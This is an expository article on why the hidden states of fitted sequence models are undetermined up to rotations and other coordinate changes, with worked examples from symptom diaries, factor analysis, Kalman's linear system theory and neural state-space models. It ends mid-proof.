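# Non-identifiability of hidden states in learned sequence models: rotational equivalence and what the states say about mechanism

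## What it means for a hidden state to be undetermined

A sequence model describes data that arrive in order, such as the words of a text, a patient's daily notes or the firing of neurons. Many such models carry a hidden state from one time step to the next. This state is a short list of unobserved numbers that accounts for the observations. It is undetermined, or non-identifiable, when different versions of it account for the observations equally well. This matters because researchers often fit these models to learn about the hidden state rather than to make forecasts. They interpret it as a mood, the stage of a disease or a decision forming in the brain.

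### Two hidden variables behind seven symptoms

Suppose a patient rates seven symptoms every evening, among them tiredness, poor sleep and worry. The ratings are noisy, but they rise and fall together, and a modeller supposes that two hidden variables lie behind them: low mood and anxiety. Those two numbers make up the *latent state* $x_t$ on day $t$ ("hidden state" means the same). A *transition function* $g$ turns today's latent state into tomorrow's. A *readout* $f$, which many authors call an emission map or a decoder, turns the latent state into the expected ratings:

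$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = f(x_t) + \eta_t .$$

The noise term $\varepsilon_t$ represents events that change the patient's actual condition, while $\eta_t$ represents careless or rounded answers, which don't change it. Fitting the model means choosing $f$, $g$ and the distributions of both noise terms to make the recorded ratings $y_t$ as probable as possible.

Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, use nearly the same pair of equations as a common framework for methods of analyzing brain recordings. Some models in medicine closely resemble the diary example. Wu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *The Continuous Latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework*, tested their model on simulated patients, some with two latent variables and seven items, before applying it to Parkinson's disease. *Latent transition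 analysis for longitudinal studies of post-acute infection syndromes* models nine post-COVID symptoms using seven hidden health states.

### Why more data cannot settle the choice

Write $m$ for low mood and $a$ for anxiety. A second modeller describes the same patient by the sum $p = m + a$ and the difference $q = m - a$. If tiredness is $3m + a$ plus noise, it is also $2p + q$ plus the same noise. Suppose low mood keeps 0.9 of its value overnight, anxiety keeps 0.5, and neither affects the other. Then tomorrow's $p$ is $0.7p + 0.2q$ and tomorrow's $q$ is $0.2p + 0.7q$, apart from the random shocks, which the second modeller converts in the same way. Both models give every possible diary exactly the same probability, even though $p$ and $q$ affect each other and $m$ and $a$ do not.

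Two models that give every possible data set the same probability are *observationally equivalent*. A model is *identifiable* when no two different settings of its parameters are observationally equivalent. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, write the condition for questionnaires with yes/no items. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $G$ for the distribution of the latent variables and $P$ for the resulting distribution of answers, they require that

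$$P_{\theta,G} = P_{\tilde\theta,\tilde G} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \tilde\theta .$$

A longer diary only helps the modeller estimate the probability distribution that the ratings come from. With unlimited data the modeller would know that distribution exactly, and both equivalent models would match it. The two models have the same likelihood for a diary of any length, so no statistical test can favour either. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) makes the same point about a forecasting model with several linear regimes, whose shared latent coordinates are generally not unique even with unlimited data. A fitting program still returns one answer, but the random starting point or a built-in preference for small weights determines which of the equivalent answers it returns, and neither is evidence about the patient.

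Adding symptoms to the questionnaire can reduce ambiguity that adding days cannot. Cui and Xu proved that if the latent variables can have any distribution, exact identifiability fails for almost every parameter setting, but the remaining ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of the number of items. Their measure of ambiguity deliberately excludes rotations of the latent axes, which a longer questionnaire does not resolve.

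### A ladder of ambiguities

Few models with a latent state are fully identifiable, so theorists describe how much remains undetermined. A model is *identifiable up to a class of transformations* when the latent states of any two equivalent versions are related by a transformation in that class. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) calls this weak identifiability and reserves "strong" for the case where the latent state is unique. It also proves that a transformation is undetectable when the transformed latent state still has a permitted distribution and a permitted readout can compensate for the change. Restricting either the distributions or the readouts therefore leaves fewer undetectable transformations, as the following list shows.

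At the top rung, any smooth invertible map of the latent space gives an equivalent model, even if it stretches the space in one place and squeezes it in another. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, place general models with neural-network readouts here. When they repeatedly trained such models from scratch on the same measurements of gene activity in cells, the clusters were similar each time, but the distances between them changed considerably. A plot of latent states at this rung therefore can't show that two patients resemble each other more than either resembles a third, or that an illness progresses at a steady pace.

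An affine map, an invertible linear map followed by a shift, can stretch, shear, rotate and move the space, but it does so uniformly and keeps straight lines straight. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves identifiability up to affine maps for models that switch between several transition functions, provided that the regimes differ enough. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a single smooth transition function with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. When states are identified only up to an affine map, a modeller cannot conclude that mood and anxiety go together, or that mood varies more than anxiety, because in some equivalent model the two are uncorrelated and vary equally.

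The next rung is rotation with translation. Cui and Xu point out that rotations and reflections remain possible even when a modeller requires latent variables to have mean zero, unit variance and no correlation. The reason is easiest to see for a Gaussian distribution. Once standardised this way, it is round like a ball, as Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) put it in *DSReg*, so it looks the same after any rotation. Some models leave shifts free as well. *Peace Sells, But Whose Songs Connect?* (2025) notes that in networks where two items connect according to the distance between their latent positions, one can slide or turn the whole cloud of positions without effect. Distances and angles are determined at this rung, but only in the chosen units. This does not justify concluding that a single axis stands for anything. Axis 1 may be mood, anxiety or any blend of them. *Rotational equivalence*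 means that models whose axes differ by a rotation or reflection fit all data equally well.

Rotating the axes is different from what neuroscientists call "rotational dynamics", in which the latent state itself moves in circles over time, as several groups have reported for the motor cortex. In the diary, rotational dynamics would mean mood and anxiety following each other through a cycle of some weeks. Wu and colleagues simulated patients both with and without such oscillations. Rotating the axes changes the numbers a modeller uses to describe a cycle, but it neither creates nor removes one.

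In the least ambiguous case, two equivalent models differ only by permutation, scaling and shift. Each learned axis matches one true variable, but the axes' order, units, zero points and signs are undetermined. Tolle and colleagues achieve this level of identifiability by adding interventions that act on different subsets of the latent variables. A modeller can then say that anxiety has its own axis, but can't tell from the model alone which axis it is, whether higher numbers mean more anxiety, or whether a 4 on one axis is more than a 2 on another.

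How much ambiguity remains in a model's hidden states depends on its assumptions, and changing just one can make a difference. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) shows that with Gaussian shocks, the latent state is determined only up to an invertible linear map, whereas non-Gaussian shocks can reduce the ambiguity in the same kind of model to the lowest level.

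Modellers can also fix the axes by stipulation. Wu and colleagues count $R^2$ free numbers for $R$ latent variables, so a model with two latent variables has four. They remove two by setting each latent variance to one, and the other two by choosing an "anchor" item for each latent variable, a symptom assumed to depend on that variable alone. A change of axes can make almost any fitted model satisfy these constraints, so the data cannot contradict them. The names given to the axes are therefore only as reliable as the clinical judgement behind the anchors, for example that worry reflects only anxiety.

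### Three claims about a fitted latent state

People who fit such models make three claims about the result, often without separating them: that an axis is a real variable, that the fitted dynamics are the system's dynamics, and that the model is the causal mechanism that produces the data.

The claim about axes fails when the hidden state is rotated, but the predictions stay the same. Song (2026), in the tutorial *Sequence Model 1*, describes a model that predicts almost perfectly but leaves position and velocity mixed together. Whether this mixing causes problems depends on how the model is used. Zheng and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable combines both positions, changing it to move the cup can also move the knife.

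Some interpretations of latent states are better supported than others. In *A deep state-space analysis framework for cancer patient latent state estimation*, Okamoto, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) fitted a neural-network model to the hospital records of 12,695 cancer patients and sorted the latent states into "dangerous", "intermediate" and "stable". They did not use deaths in the fitting, so a difference in survival between the groups is real information about patients. The borders between the groups are less certain, because they sorted the states with k-means clustering, which relies on distances in the latent space, and a model with flexible neural networks may well be identified too weakly for those distances to mean much. *Inferring Trajectories of Psychotic Disorders Using Dynamic Causal Modeling* is more cautious, putting the names of its latent levels, "pathophysiology" and "psychopathology",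 in quotation marks and treating them as abstractions that commit to no specific disease process.

The claim about dynamics concerns properties of the transition function as a whole, such as whether a bad spell fades in days or weeks, or whether the patient has one resting condition or two. It can be true even when the claim about axes is false. The two modellers of the diary disagree about which variable affects which, but both find one pattern of the state that shrinks to 0.9 of its size overnight and another that shrinks to 0.5.

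The causal claim needs still more support. Insomnia and tiredness might occur together because a hidden illness causes both, or because each causes the other. Or they might be unrelated in the population and correlated only in a clinic's files, because people were referred there if they had enough symptoms of either kind. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved that standard models of these three mechanisms give the same distribution for yes/no data. The formula for mutual influence contains the exponential of a squared sum of the items, which equals an average over a hidden variable that acts on each item separately, so the same formula also describes a hidden cause. Their proof covers symptoms at one moment, but Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, report similar relationships between models for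 time series.

*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that an equivalent model always exists but need not be equally plausible, since a simple restriction in one model often becomes one without a clear meaning in the other. Simple versions of the rival accounts also make different, testable predictions. For instance, a network with few links and a model with a single hidden cause imply different relations between plain correlations between symptoms and correlations that hold the other symptoms constant. Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism*, made such a comparison in 1,482 adolescents and found that mutual influence explained change in their general level of mental-health problems better than a common cause did. So the equivalence means that a good fit cannot establish the mechanism, but specific mechanisms can still be tested against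 each other.

### Relabelling and wrong dynamics

Non-identifiability covers two problems, one much more serious than the other. The less serious one is relabelling, as in the example of the two modellers of the diary. Their models differ only in coordinates, so a formula translates one into the other, and both always give the same forecasts. The difference doesn't matter to anyone who cares about the patient's course rather than the names of the axes.

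A worse problem arises when two models fit the available data equally well but disagree about the system's dynamics, and no change of coordinates reconciles them. Consider a patient whose mood has been low for a month. Mood may drift back to normal by itself while new bad events keep pushing it down. It may instead have no pull in any direction and stay wherever the last event left it, which theorists call a line attractor. Or it may have two resting states, one well and one ill, with a barrier between them. Tolle and colleagues simulated three counterparts of these systems from research on decision-making, where the rival mechanisms can produce indistinguishable trajectories. The mechanism makes a large difference to treatment, because one hard push would cure a patient with two resting states but would soon wear off in a patient whose mood is kept low by repeated bad events.

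Tolle and colleagues separate two sources of such errors. The data may be consistent with several different dynamics, or the true dynamics may lie outside the class of models that the researcher allows. Their simulations of the system with two resting conditions show both. Even a flexible nonlinear model failed to recover the transitions between the two conditions without interventions, and a linear model merged the conditions into one even when interventions were included. Researchers commonly measure how well a model reconstructs a recording after processing all of it, but in these simulations that score stayed near its maximum even when the recovered latent states were wrong. A *rollout*, in which the model runs forward from a starting state without further observations, gave a far better indication of whether the states were right.

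## Linear models: why any change of axes gives the same predictions

If the transition function and the readout are both linear, a few lines of algebra show which relabellings of the hidden states leave a model's predictions unchanged. Psychologists encountered this non-identifiability early, in factor analysis, a model with hidden variables but no time steps.

### Factor analysis and varimax

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden variables called factors. For exam results it takes the form

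$$y = \Lambda z + e,$$

where $y$ holds a student's scores relative to the average, $z$ holds the student's factors and $e$ holds errors peculiar to each exam. The entries of $\Lambda$, called loadings, give the strength with which each exam depends on each factor. In the Gaussian version the factors are independent with variance one, and the errors have a diagonal covariance matrix $\Psi$. The scores then have covariance $\Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi$, and nothing else in the model affects their distribution.

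Let $R$ be a rotation or reflection, which means that $R^\top R = I$. Replace the factors by $z' = Rz$ and the loadings by $\Lambda' = \Lambda R^\top$. The new factors are still independent with variance one, and

$$\Lambda'\Lambda'^\top = \Lambda R^\top R \Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top .$$

Two exams are enough to show the effect, though real analyses use many. Suppose an essay exam has loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two factors, and a geometry exam has loadings of 0.2 and 0.8. An analyst would probably call the factors verbal and mathematical ability. After a 45-degree rotation, both exams have a loading of 0.71 on one factor, and the essay and geometry exams have loadings of 0.42 and −0.42 on the other. A second analyst would call these factors general ability and relative strength in verbal over mathematical work. Both versions predict a covariance of 0.32 between the exams.

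Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, count Charles Spearman among the early critics of rotating factors, and credit Anderson and Rubin with the 1956 proof that all rotations fit equally well under the Gaussian model. Psychologists went on rotating anyway, because it made the factors easier to read. The most popular method is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It chooses the rotation that makes the squared loadings $L_{ik}^2$ in each column as unequal as possible, by maximising

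$$v = \sum_{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_{ik}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_{ik}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

For the two exams, $v$ is 0.18 when the factors are verbal and mathematical ability and zero when they are general ability and a leaning, so varimax selects the first pair. Varimax favours tables in which each exam depends mainly on one factor, and it would select the same pair if general ability were the real cause, so the result is not evidence that students have two separate abilities. Under the Gaussian model, varimax is a convention for choosing axes.

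That conclusion depends on the Gaussian assumption. Rohe and Zeng proved that varimax estimates the actual factors, apart from their order and signs, when the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. A factor that is exactly zero in more than five cases out of six always has such tails. When they analysed the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the plotted points lay along streaks, which a Gaussian cloud would not have, and varimax rotated the axes to line up with them. The method also needs a great deal of data near the Gaussian case. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size that guarantees recovery of the rotation, and this size grows without limit as the tails approach Gaussian ones.

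### Adding time

The linear-Gaussian state-space model gives the factors a memory:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + b + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + d + \eta_t .$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ have covariance $Q$, the readout noise $\eta_t$ has covariance $S$, and the first state has mean $\mu$ and covariance $P_1$. One might hope that the dynamics would fix the axes, since the latent variables now have to predict their own future as well as the data. They don't. Take any invertible matrix $R$ and define $x'_t = Rx_t$. Multiplying the transition equation by $R$ and substituting $x_t = R^{-1}x'_t$ gives

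$$
\begin{aligned}
x'_{t+1} &= RAx_t + Rb + R\varepsilon_t \\
&= (RAR^{-1})\,x'_t + Rb + R\varepsilon_t, \\
y_t &= (CR^{-1})\,x'_t + d + \eta_t .
\end{aligned}
$$

The new shocks $R\varepsilon_t$ are again Gaussian, with covariance $RQR^\top$. So the relabelled model belongs to the same class, with parameters

$$A' = RAR^{-1},\quad C' = CR^{-1},\quad Q' = RQR^\top,\quad b' = Rb,\quad \mu' = R\mu,\quad P_1' = RP_1R^\top .$$

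The observations $y_t$ are unchanged, so the two models are observationally equivalent. $R$ can also stretch and shear the axes, because this model does not require its latent variables to have unit variance.

DePasquale Lab's *Understanding Non-Identifiability in Linear Dynamical Systems*, a programming tutorial, checks the algebra on a simulated system with three latent variables, eight measured signals and 200 time steps. The original model and six copies with changed axes all had a log-likelihood of −826.154686, differing only by rounding error (about $10^{-13}$). The tutorial then compares the latent states by Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of states closest to another. After alignment, the states of the five copies with rotated or reordered axes matched the original essentially perfectly. The sixth copy, whose axes were stretched and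 shrunk, still had a relative error of 71%, although its predictions were just as good. Comparing two fits by rotation alone can therefore make equivalent models look different.

The zero point of the latent state is just as arbitrary. Let $x'_t = x_t + c$ for any fixed vector $c$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
x'_{t+1} &= A(x'_t - c) + b + \varepsilon_t + c \\
&= Ax'_t + \big[b + (I-A)c\big] + \varepsilon_t, \\
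y_t &= C(x'_t - c) + d + \eta_t = Cx'_t + (d - Cc) + \eta_t ,
\end{aligned}
$$

so $b' = b + (I-A)c$ and $d' = d - Cc$, while $A$, $C$ and both noise covariances stay the same. Suppose low mood keeps 0.9 of its value overnight and has no offset. If a modeller adds 10 to the scale, the new equation has a constant upward push of 1 per day, which holds mood near 10. The push looks like a chronic stress in the patient's life, but it comes entirely from the choice of zero. Modellers often set $b = 0$, which removes this freedom as long as no pattern in the latent state persists without decay.

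Another common convention is to set the shock covariance to $Q = I$, which makes the shocks independent and equal in size. Some $R$ always achieves this if $Q$ is invertible, for example $R = Q^{-1/2}$. A further change of axes must then keep $Q' = I$:

$$Q' = RIR^\top = RR^\top = I .$$

This equation defines rotations and reflections, so the only affine changes of the latent state still allowed are rotations, reflections and shifts. The convention reduces the number of free parameters in $R$ from four to one (the angle of rotation) with two latent variables, and from 100 to 45 with ten.

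### Independent variables or mutual excitation

Take two latent variables with $Q = I$, no offsets, and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$R$ is a 45-degree rotation, and it turns the transition matrix into

$$A' = RAR^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.2\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $A'$ are the transition rules of the two modellers of the symptom diary. A reader would interpret $A$ as independent decay and $A'$ as mutual excitation. Here the shocks are also independent and equal in size in both models, so the noise gives no reason to prefer either one. With the readout adjusted to $CR^{-1}$, no data can distinguish the two models.

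A single push shows where the apparent excitation comes from. If the coupled model starts at $(1, 0)$ and receives no further shocks, its second variable rises from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.28, as if the first were driving it. In the independent model, the same starting state is $(0.71, -0.71)$. The second coupled variable is the sum of the two independent variables divided by $\sqrt2$. It starts at zero because they cancel, and it rises because the negative one fades faster.

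A rotation by $\theta$ produces a coupling of $0.2\sin 2\theta$, so the coupling in equivalent models can take any value from −0.2 to 0.2. The data are therefore compatible with mutual excitation, mutual inhibition and no interaction.

Requiring $A$ to be diagonal, with no coupling, determines the axes up to order and scale if the diagonal entries differ, as 0.9 and 0.5 do, because no other change of axes keeps the matrix diagonal. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* therefore goes too far in saying that a diagonal $A$ does not restore identifiability when the shocks are Gaussian. But the data can't contradict this requirement, since a change of axes can make almost any $A$ with real decay rates diagonal. Also requiring independent shocks is a real restriction, which many systems violate. When a system satisfies both requirements,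 a defender of the independent model can argue that the coupled model is less plausible because it needs each variable to excite the other exactly as strongly as it is excited, which would be a coincidence. That argument is reasonable, but the fit of the two models has no bearing on it.

As in the diary, the readers do agree about how fast activity fades. An eigenvalue of $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some pattern $v$ satisfies $Av = \lambda v$, so that one step multiplies the pattern by $\lambda$. After a change of axes,

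$$A'(Rv) = RAR^{-1}Rv = RAv = \lambda (Rv),$$

so the same eigenvalue belongs to the relabelled pattern $Rv$. Both matrices in the example have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. The time a pattern takes to fall to 37% of its size is $-1/\ln|\lambda|$, or about 9.5 steps for one pattern and 1.4 for the other. Cycles survive too. Two of the eigenvalues in DePasquale Lab's simulation form the complex pair $0.85 \pm 0.087i$, which means a cycle of about 62 steps that fades with a decay time of about 6, and all six relabelled copies had the same pair.

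### When equal behaviour implies equal models

The algebra so far shows that a change of axes never alters the predictions, but not whether two linear models with the same predictions can differ in any other way. Kalman (1963) answered this question in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* for systems with inputs that an experimenter controls, such as a voltage applied to a circuit. He called the state "an abstract quantity", unlike inputs and outputs, which have a concrete physical meaning, and asked how much of a system one can reconstruct from the relation between its inputs and outputs.

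Kalman worked in continuous time. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, gives the version in discrete steps. Without noise or offsets the model is

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k ,$$

where $u_k$ is the input. Start it at $x_0 = 0$, apply one unit of input at step 0 and nothing afterwards. The outputs are then $CB$, $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on, a sequence called the impulse response. A change of axes turns $B$ into $RB$ and leaves the sequence alone:

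$$C'A'^kB' = CR^{-1}\,(RA^kR^{-1})\,RB = CA^kB .$$

Kalman's theorem is the converse. If two models have the same impulse response and both are minimal, meaning that neither has more latent variables than it needs to produce that response, then some invertible $R$ turns one into the other. De Schutter adds that this $R$ is unique.

The proof for discrete time starts by stacking $C, CA, CA^2, \dots$ into a tall matrix $O$ and setting $B, AB, A^2B, \dots$ side by side in a wide matrix $K$. The product $OK$, known as a Hankel matrix, contains only terms of the impulse response, so two models with equal responses satisfy $OK = O'K'$, where primes mark the second model. Minimality guarantees that $O'$ has a left inverse and $K$ a right inverse. Multiplying by the left inverse of $O'$ gives $K' = RK$ for a square matrix $R$, and multiplying by the right inverse of $K$ gives $O = O'R$. Because $OK$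 and $O'K'$ have the same rank, $R$ is invertible. The responses also agree one step later, so $OAK = O'A'K'$. Substituting for $O$ and $K'$ gives $O'RAK = O'A'RK$, and cancelling $O'$ and $K$ leaves $RA = A'R$, or $A' = RAR^{-1}$. The first blocks of $K' = RK$ and $O = O'R$ give $B' = RB$ and $C' = CR^{-1}$.

Ho and Kalman turned the idea into a method for building a model from a measured impulse response. In De Schutter's account, the rank of the Hankel matrix gives the smallest possible number of latent variables. One then factors the matrix into a tall matrix $O$ and a wide matrix $K$, and reads $A$, $B$ and $C$ from them. The axes are arbitrary because $OK$ also equals $(OR^{-1})(RK)$ for any invertible matrix $R$, so the same Hankel matrix can be factored in many ways.

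For the independent model above, with $B = (1,1)^\top$ and $C = (1,1)$, the impulse response is $0.9^k + 0.5^k$, or 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and so on. Each term from the third onwards is 1.4 times the previous one minus 0.45 times the one before that. This recurrence has the characteristic equation $\lambda^2 = 1.4\lambda - 0.45$, whose solutions are the decay rates 0.9 and 0.5. So an experimenter can find the decay rates from the outputs alone, without choosing any axes.

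### What minimality requires

De Schutter states Kalman's criterion that a model is minimal exactly when it is controllable and observable. It is controllable if the inputs can steer the latent state to any value. It is observable if the inputs and outputs together determine the starting state, so that every direction of the latent space eventually affects the outputs. Kalman showed that any linear system splits into four parts according to whether the inputs reach a part and whether the outputs depend on it. The impulse response determines only the part that is both controllable and observable.

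Kalman's example of what can go wrong has three latent variables. One component of the system grows like $e^{2t}$, but the readout cancels it exactly, and the relation between input and output looks like that of a two-variable system in which everything decays. An engineer who knew only that relation would think the system stable. Kalman pointed out that in an analog computer programmed with such redundant parts, electrical noise could excite a growing component until the machine left its working range.

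Fitted models can be misleading in a similar way when the modeller allows too many latent variables. If two are enough for the data, a third that the readout does not use can have an eigenvalue of 0.1 or 0.99 without changing the likelihood. An eigenvalue of 0.99 would suggest a memory of about 100 steps, but there would be no evidence for it. The necessary variables are also harder to count with real data, because noise usually gives the Hankel matrix full rank. In the procedure by Kung that De Schutter describes, the modeller has to decide which of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate components, are large enough to keep.

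The starting state also matters, because a component that no input reaches can still affect the data if it starts away from zero and the readout depends on it. The course text from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that the controllable and observable part determines the outputs only if the system starts at zero, and that the whole observable part contributes otherwise.

Sampling can hide dynamics that would be visible in a continuous record. Kalman warned that a system may lose controllability or observability if the interval between observations resonates with one of its cycles. For example, a seven-day mood cycle looks like a constant in a diary kept only on Sundays. His strongest conclusion also requires the system's rules to stay the same over time. If they change, a stable model and an unstable one can have the same impulse response, so input-output data may not determine even whether disturbances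 die out.

### When nobody measures the inputs

In a symptom diary, and in many brain recordings, the inputs are shocks that nobody observes. The evidence then consists of the outputs' averages and their autocovariances, the covariances between observations at different times. *Exact identifiability analysis* (2025) notes that these completely define a Gaussian process. Once the process has settled down, with $P$ as the covariance of its latent state, the autocovariance at a lag of $k \geq 1$ steps is

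$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_{t+k}, y_t) = CA^kPC^\top = CA^{k-1}N, \qquad N = APC^\top .$$

This has the same form as an impulse response, with $N$ in place of $B$, so Kalman's argument applies. If the triple $(A, N, C)$ is minimal, the data determine $A$ and $C$ up to a change of axes. *Expressivity of Hidden Markov Chains vs. Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as the first step in reconstructing a model. The second, more delicate step is to divide the remaining variance between shocks and readout noise so that both have valid covariance matrices.

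The division is unique if $A$ is invertible and the columns of $C$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many signals as latent variables. Models that make the same predictions then differ only by a change of axes, and setting $Q = I$ leaves exactly rotations, reflections and shifts. With fewer signals, models can differ in other ways too. For one signal and two latent variables, $A$, $C$, $Q$ and $S$ contain ten free numbers. Choosing the axes fixes four, leaving six, but the signal's autocovariances depend on only five. Two models can therefore agree on the decay rates and all predictions but attribute different amounts of variation to real events and to careless answers, and no change of axes removes the difference.

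The response to a shock is also less certain than the response to a measured input. *The Identification Problem for Linear Rational Expectations Models* (2019) shows that, in a class of economic models with unseen Gaussian shocks, the data determine the relation from shocks to outputs only up to a rotation or reflection. Even that requires invertibility, which roughly means that one can recover the shocks from present and past outputs. A claim such as "a shock to anxiety raises tiredness for three days" therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike a claim about a measured drug dose.

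This problem remains even when every variable is observed. *Causal Discovery in Structural VAR Models Under Equal Noise Variance* (2026) studies models without hidden states, whose equations can include effects within a single time step. If all the noise terms have the same variance, rotating the equations or rescaling them all by a common factor leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

Economists often handle the ambiguity with a rule that selects one rotation. *Principled Identification of Structural Dynamic Models* (2025) proposes the rotation whose shocks correlate most strongly, on average, with the errors in forecasting the corresponding observed variables. The paper warns against testing such a rule on simulated data to see whether it recovers the rotation used in the simulation. If the estimate uses only the covariances of the forecast errors, no procedure can recover that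 rotation without imposing the same restrictions the simulation's designer used.

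## Neural-network state-space models: what is left open and which assumptions narrow it

A linear model does not determine the axes of the latent state. When neural networks replace the matrices $A$ and $C$, the choice of coordinates becomes much wider, because the networks can compensate for nonlinear changes of coordinates as well as linear ones. The main way to narrow the choice is to make an assumption about the random shocks.

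### Curved changes of coordinates

Take a system without shocks, $x_{t+1} = g(x_t)$ and $y_t = f(x_t) + \eta_t$, and let $h$ be any smooth map with a smooth inverse. Define $x'_t = h(x_t)$. Substituting $x_t = h^{-1}(x'_t)$ gives

$$x'_{t+1} = h\big(g(h^{-1}(x'_t))\big), \qquad y_t = f\big(h^{-1}(x'_t)\big) + \eta_t .$$

The relabelled model has the transition function $h \circ g \circ h^{-1}$ and the readout $f \circ h^{-1}$, where $\circ$ means applying the right-hand function first. Flexible networks can represent both functions, and every prediction stays the same. The linear calculation is the special case $h(x) = Rx$.

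Suppose one modeller records a patient's low mood as $x$, which keeps 0.9 of its value each day and so returns to zero. A second modeller records it as $x' = e^x$, which rests at 1 and follows the rule $x'_{t+1} = (x'_t)^{0.9}$. At $x' = 20$, a deep low, the patient moves 27% of the way back to rest in one day. At $x' = 0.05$, an equally strong high on the first modeller's scale, the patient moves less than 2% of the way. The second modeller would report that people recover quickly from lows and very slowly from highs, while the first would report that they recover equally fast from both, even though the two models always make the same forecasts.

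Assumptions about the shocks can restrict this freedom. If $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + \varepsilon_t$, the second modeller gets $x'_{t+1} = (x'_t)^{0.9}\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$. The shock now multiplies the state, so it has a larger effect when $x'$ is high, and its distribution is skewed. The two models are still equivalent if the noise can take any form, but requiring additive Gaussian noise with constant variance rules out the second.

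### A negative result about independent sources

Researchers first encountered the curved ambiguity in data without a time order. Independent component analysis assumes that the measurements are mixtures of statistically independent hidden sources, such as voices picked up by several microphones, and tries to recover those sources. It succeeds if the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it fails for general nonlinear mixing. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

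The construction starts from two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$, say tonight's tiredness and worry on continuous scales. Keep $z_1 = x_1$ as the first source. For the second, take the percentile of tonight's worry among all evenings with the same tiredness:

$$z_2 = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every level of tiredness, so $z_2$ is independent of $z_1$. Tiredness therefore qualifies as an independent source, but so does the sum of tiredness and worry, or almost any other smooth function of the two, because the same construction works with that function in place of $x_1$. Knowing the distribution of each true source doesn't remove the ambiguity, because one can transform $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately to match those distributions.

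Many neural-network methods add a rotation problem to this one. A variational autoencoder uses one network to compress each observation into a few latent variables $z$ and a second, the decoder, to reconstruct the observation from them. It usually assumes that $z$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, which stays the same under any rotation $R$. If $z$ is rotated by $R$, the decoder can compensate by multiplying its first layer of weights by $R^{-1}$, which leaves the likelihood unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that these models have the same rotation problem as factor analysis and make the nonlinear problem worse.

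Some maps other than rotations also leave a Gaussian cloud unchanged. In two dimensions, one can turn each circle around the origin by an angle that depends on its radius, such as 10 degrees near the centre and 90 degrees far out. This bends straight lines into spirals, but each circle keeps the same probability, spread evenly around it. A path that is straight in one model's latent space can therefore be a spiral in that of another model that fits the data equally well.

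Darmois's construction treats each evening as a separate draw and ignores their order, which provides more evidence. If two sources are independent as time series, today's value of one is also independent of the other's values yesterday and a week ago, and most false sources fail some of these conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems showing that sources can be recovered this way when the sources have enough structure over time, but these theorems assume that the sources do not influence each other. Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, call that assumption unrealistic for a dynamical system, where the whole past state normally affects each part of the next one.

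### Why constant Gaussian noise rules out curved maps

Tolle and colleagues proved that a common assumption about the shocks removes every curved ambiguity, even when the latent variables influence each other. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The readout $f$ is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and never gives two latent states the same noiseless observation. A photograph of a moving cart violates this condition if the state includes speed, because one picture doesn't show how fast the cart is going.
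- The shocks are Gaussian with the same covariance $Q$ everywhere, and they reach every direction of the latent space. In symbols, $x_t$ given $x_{t-1}$ has the distribution $\mathcal N(g(x_{t-1}), Q)$.
- The transition function $g$ is smooth, and at one point $x^*$ or more its Jacobian $J_g$, the matrix of its partial derivatives, is invertible. Near that point, a small change of today's state in any direction affects tomorrow's.

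They also assume that the rival models share the same measurement noise, and that this noise can be removed from the data mathematically, as additive Gaussian noise can. This avoids a problem found even in linear models, where the same variation can count as real events in one model and as careless answers in another.

Under these conditions, any two models that fit the data equally well have latent states related by $\hat x_t = Mx_t + c$, with $M$ invertible. The proof considers the map $\psi = \hat f^{-1} \circ f$, which takes a state of the first model to the observation it produces, and from there to the second model's state. Both models give each transition the same probability, so their densities differ only by the factor by which $\psi$ stretches volume:

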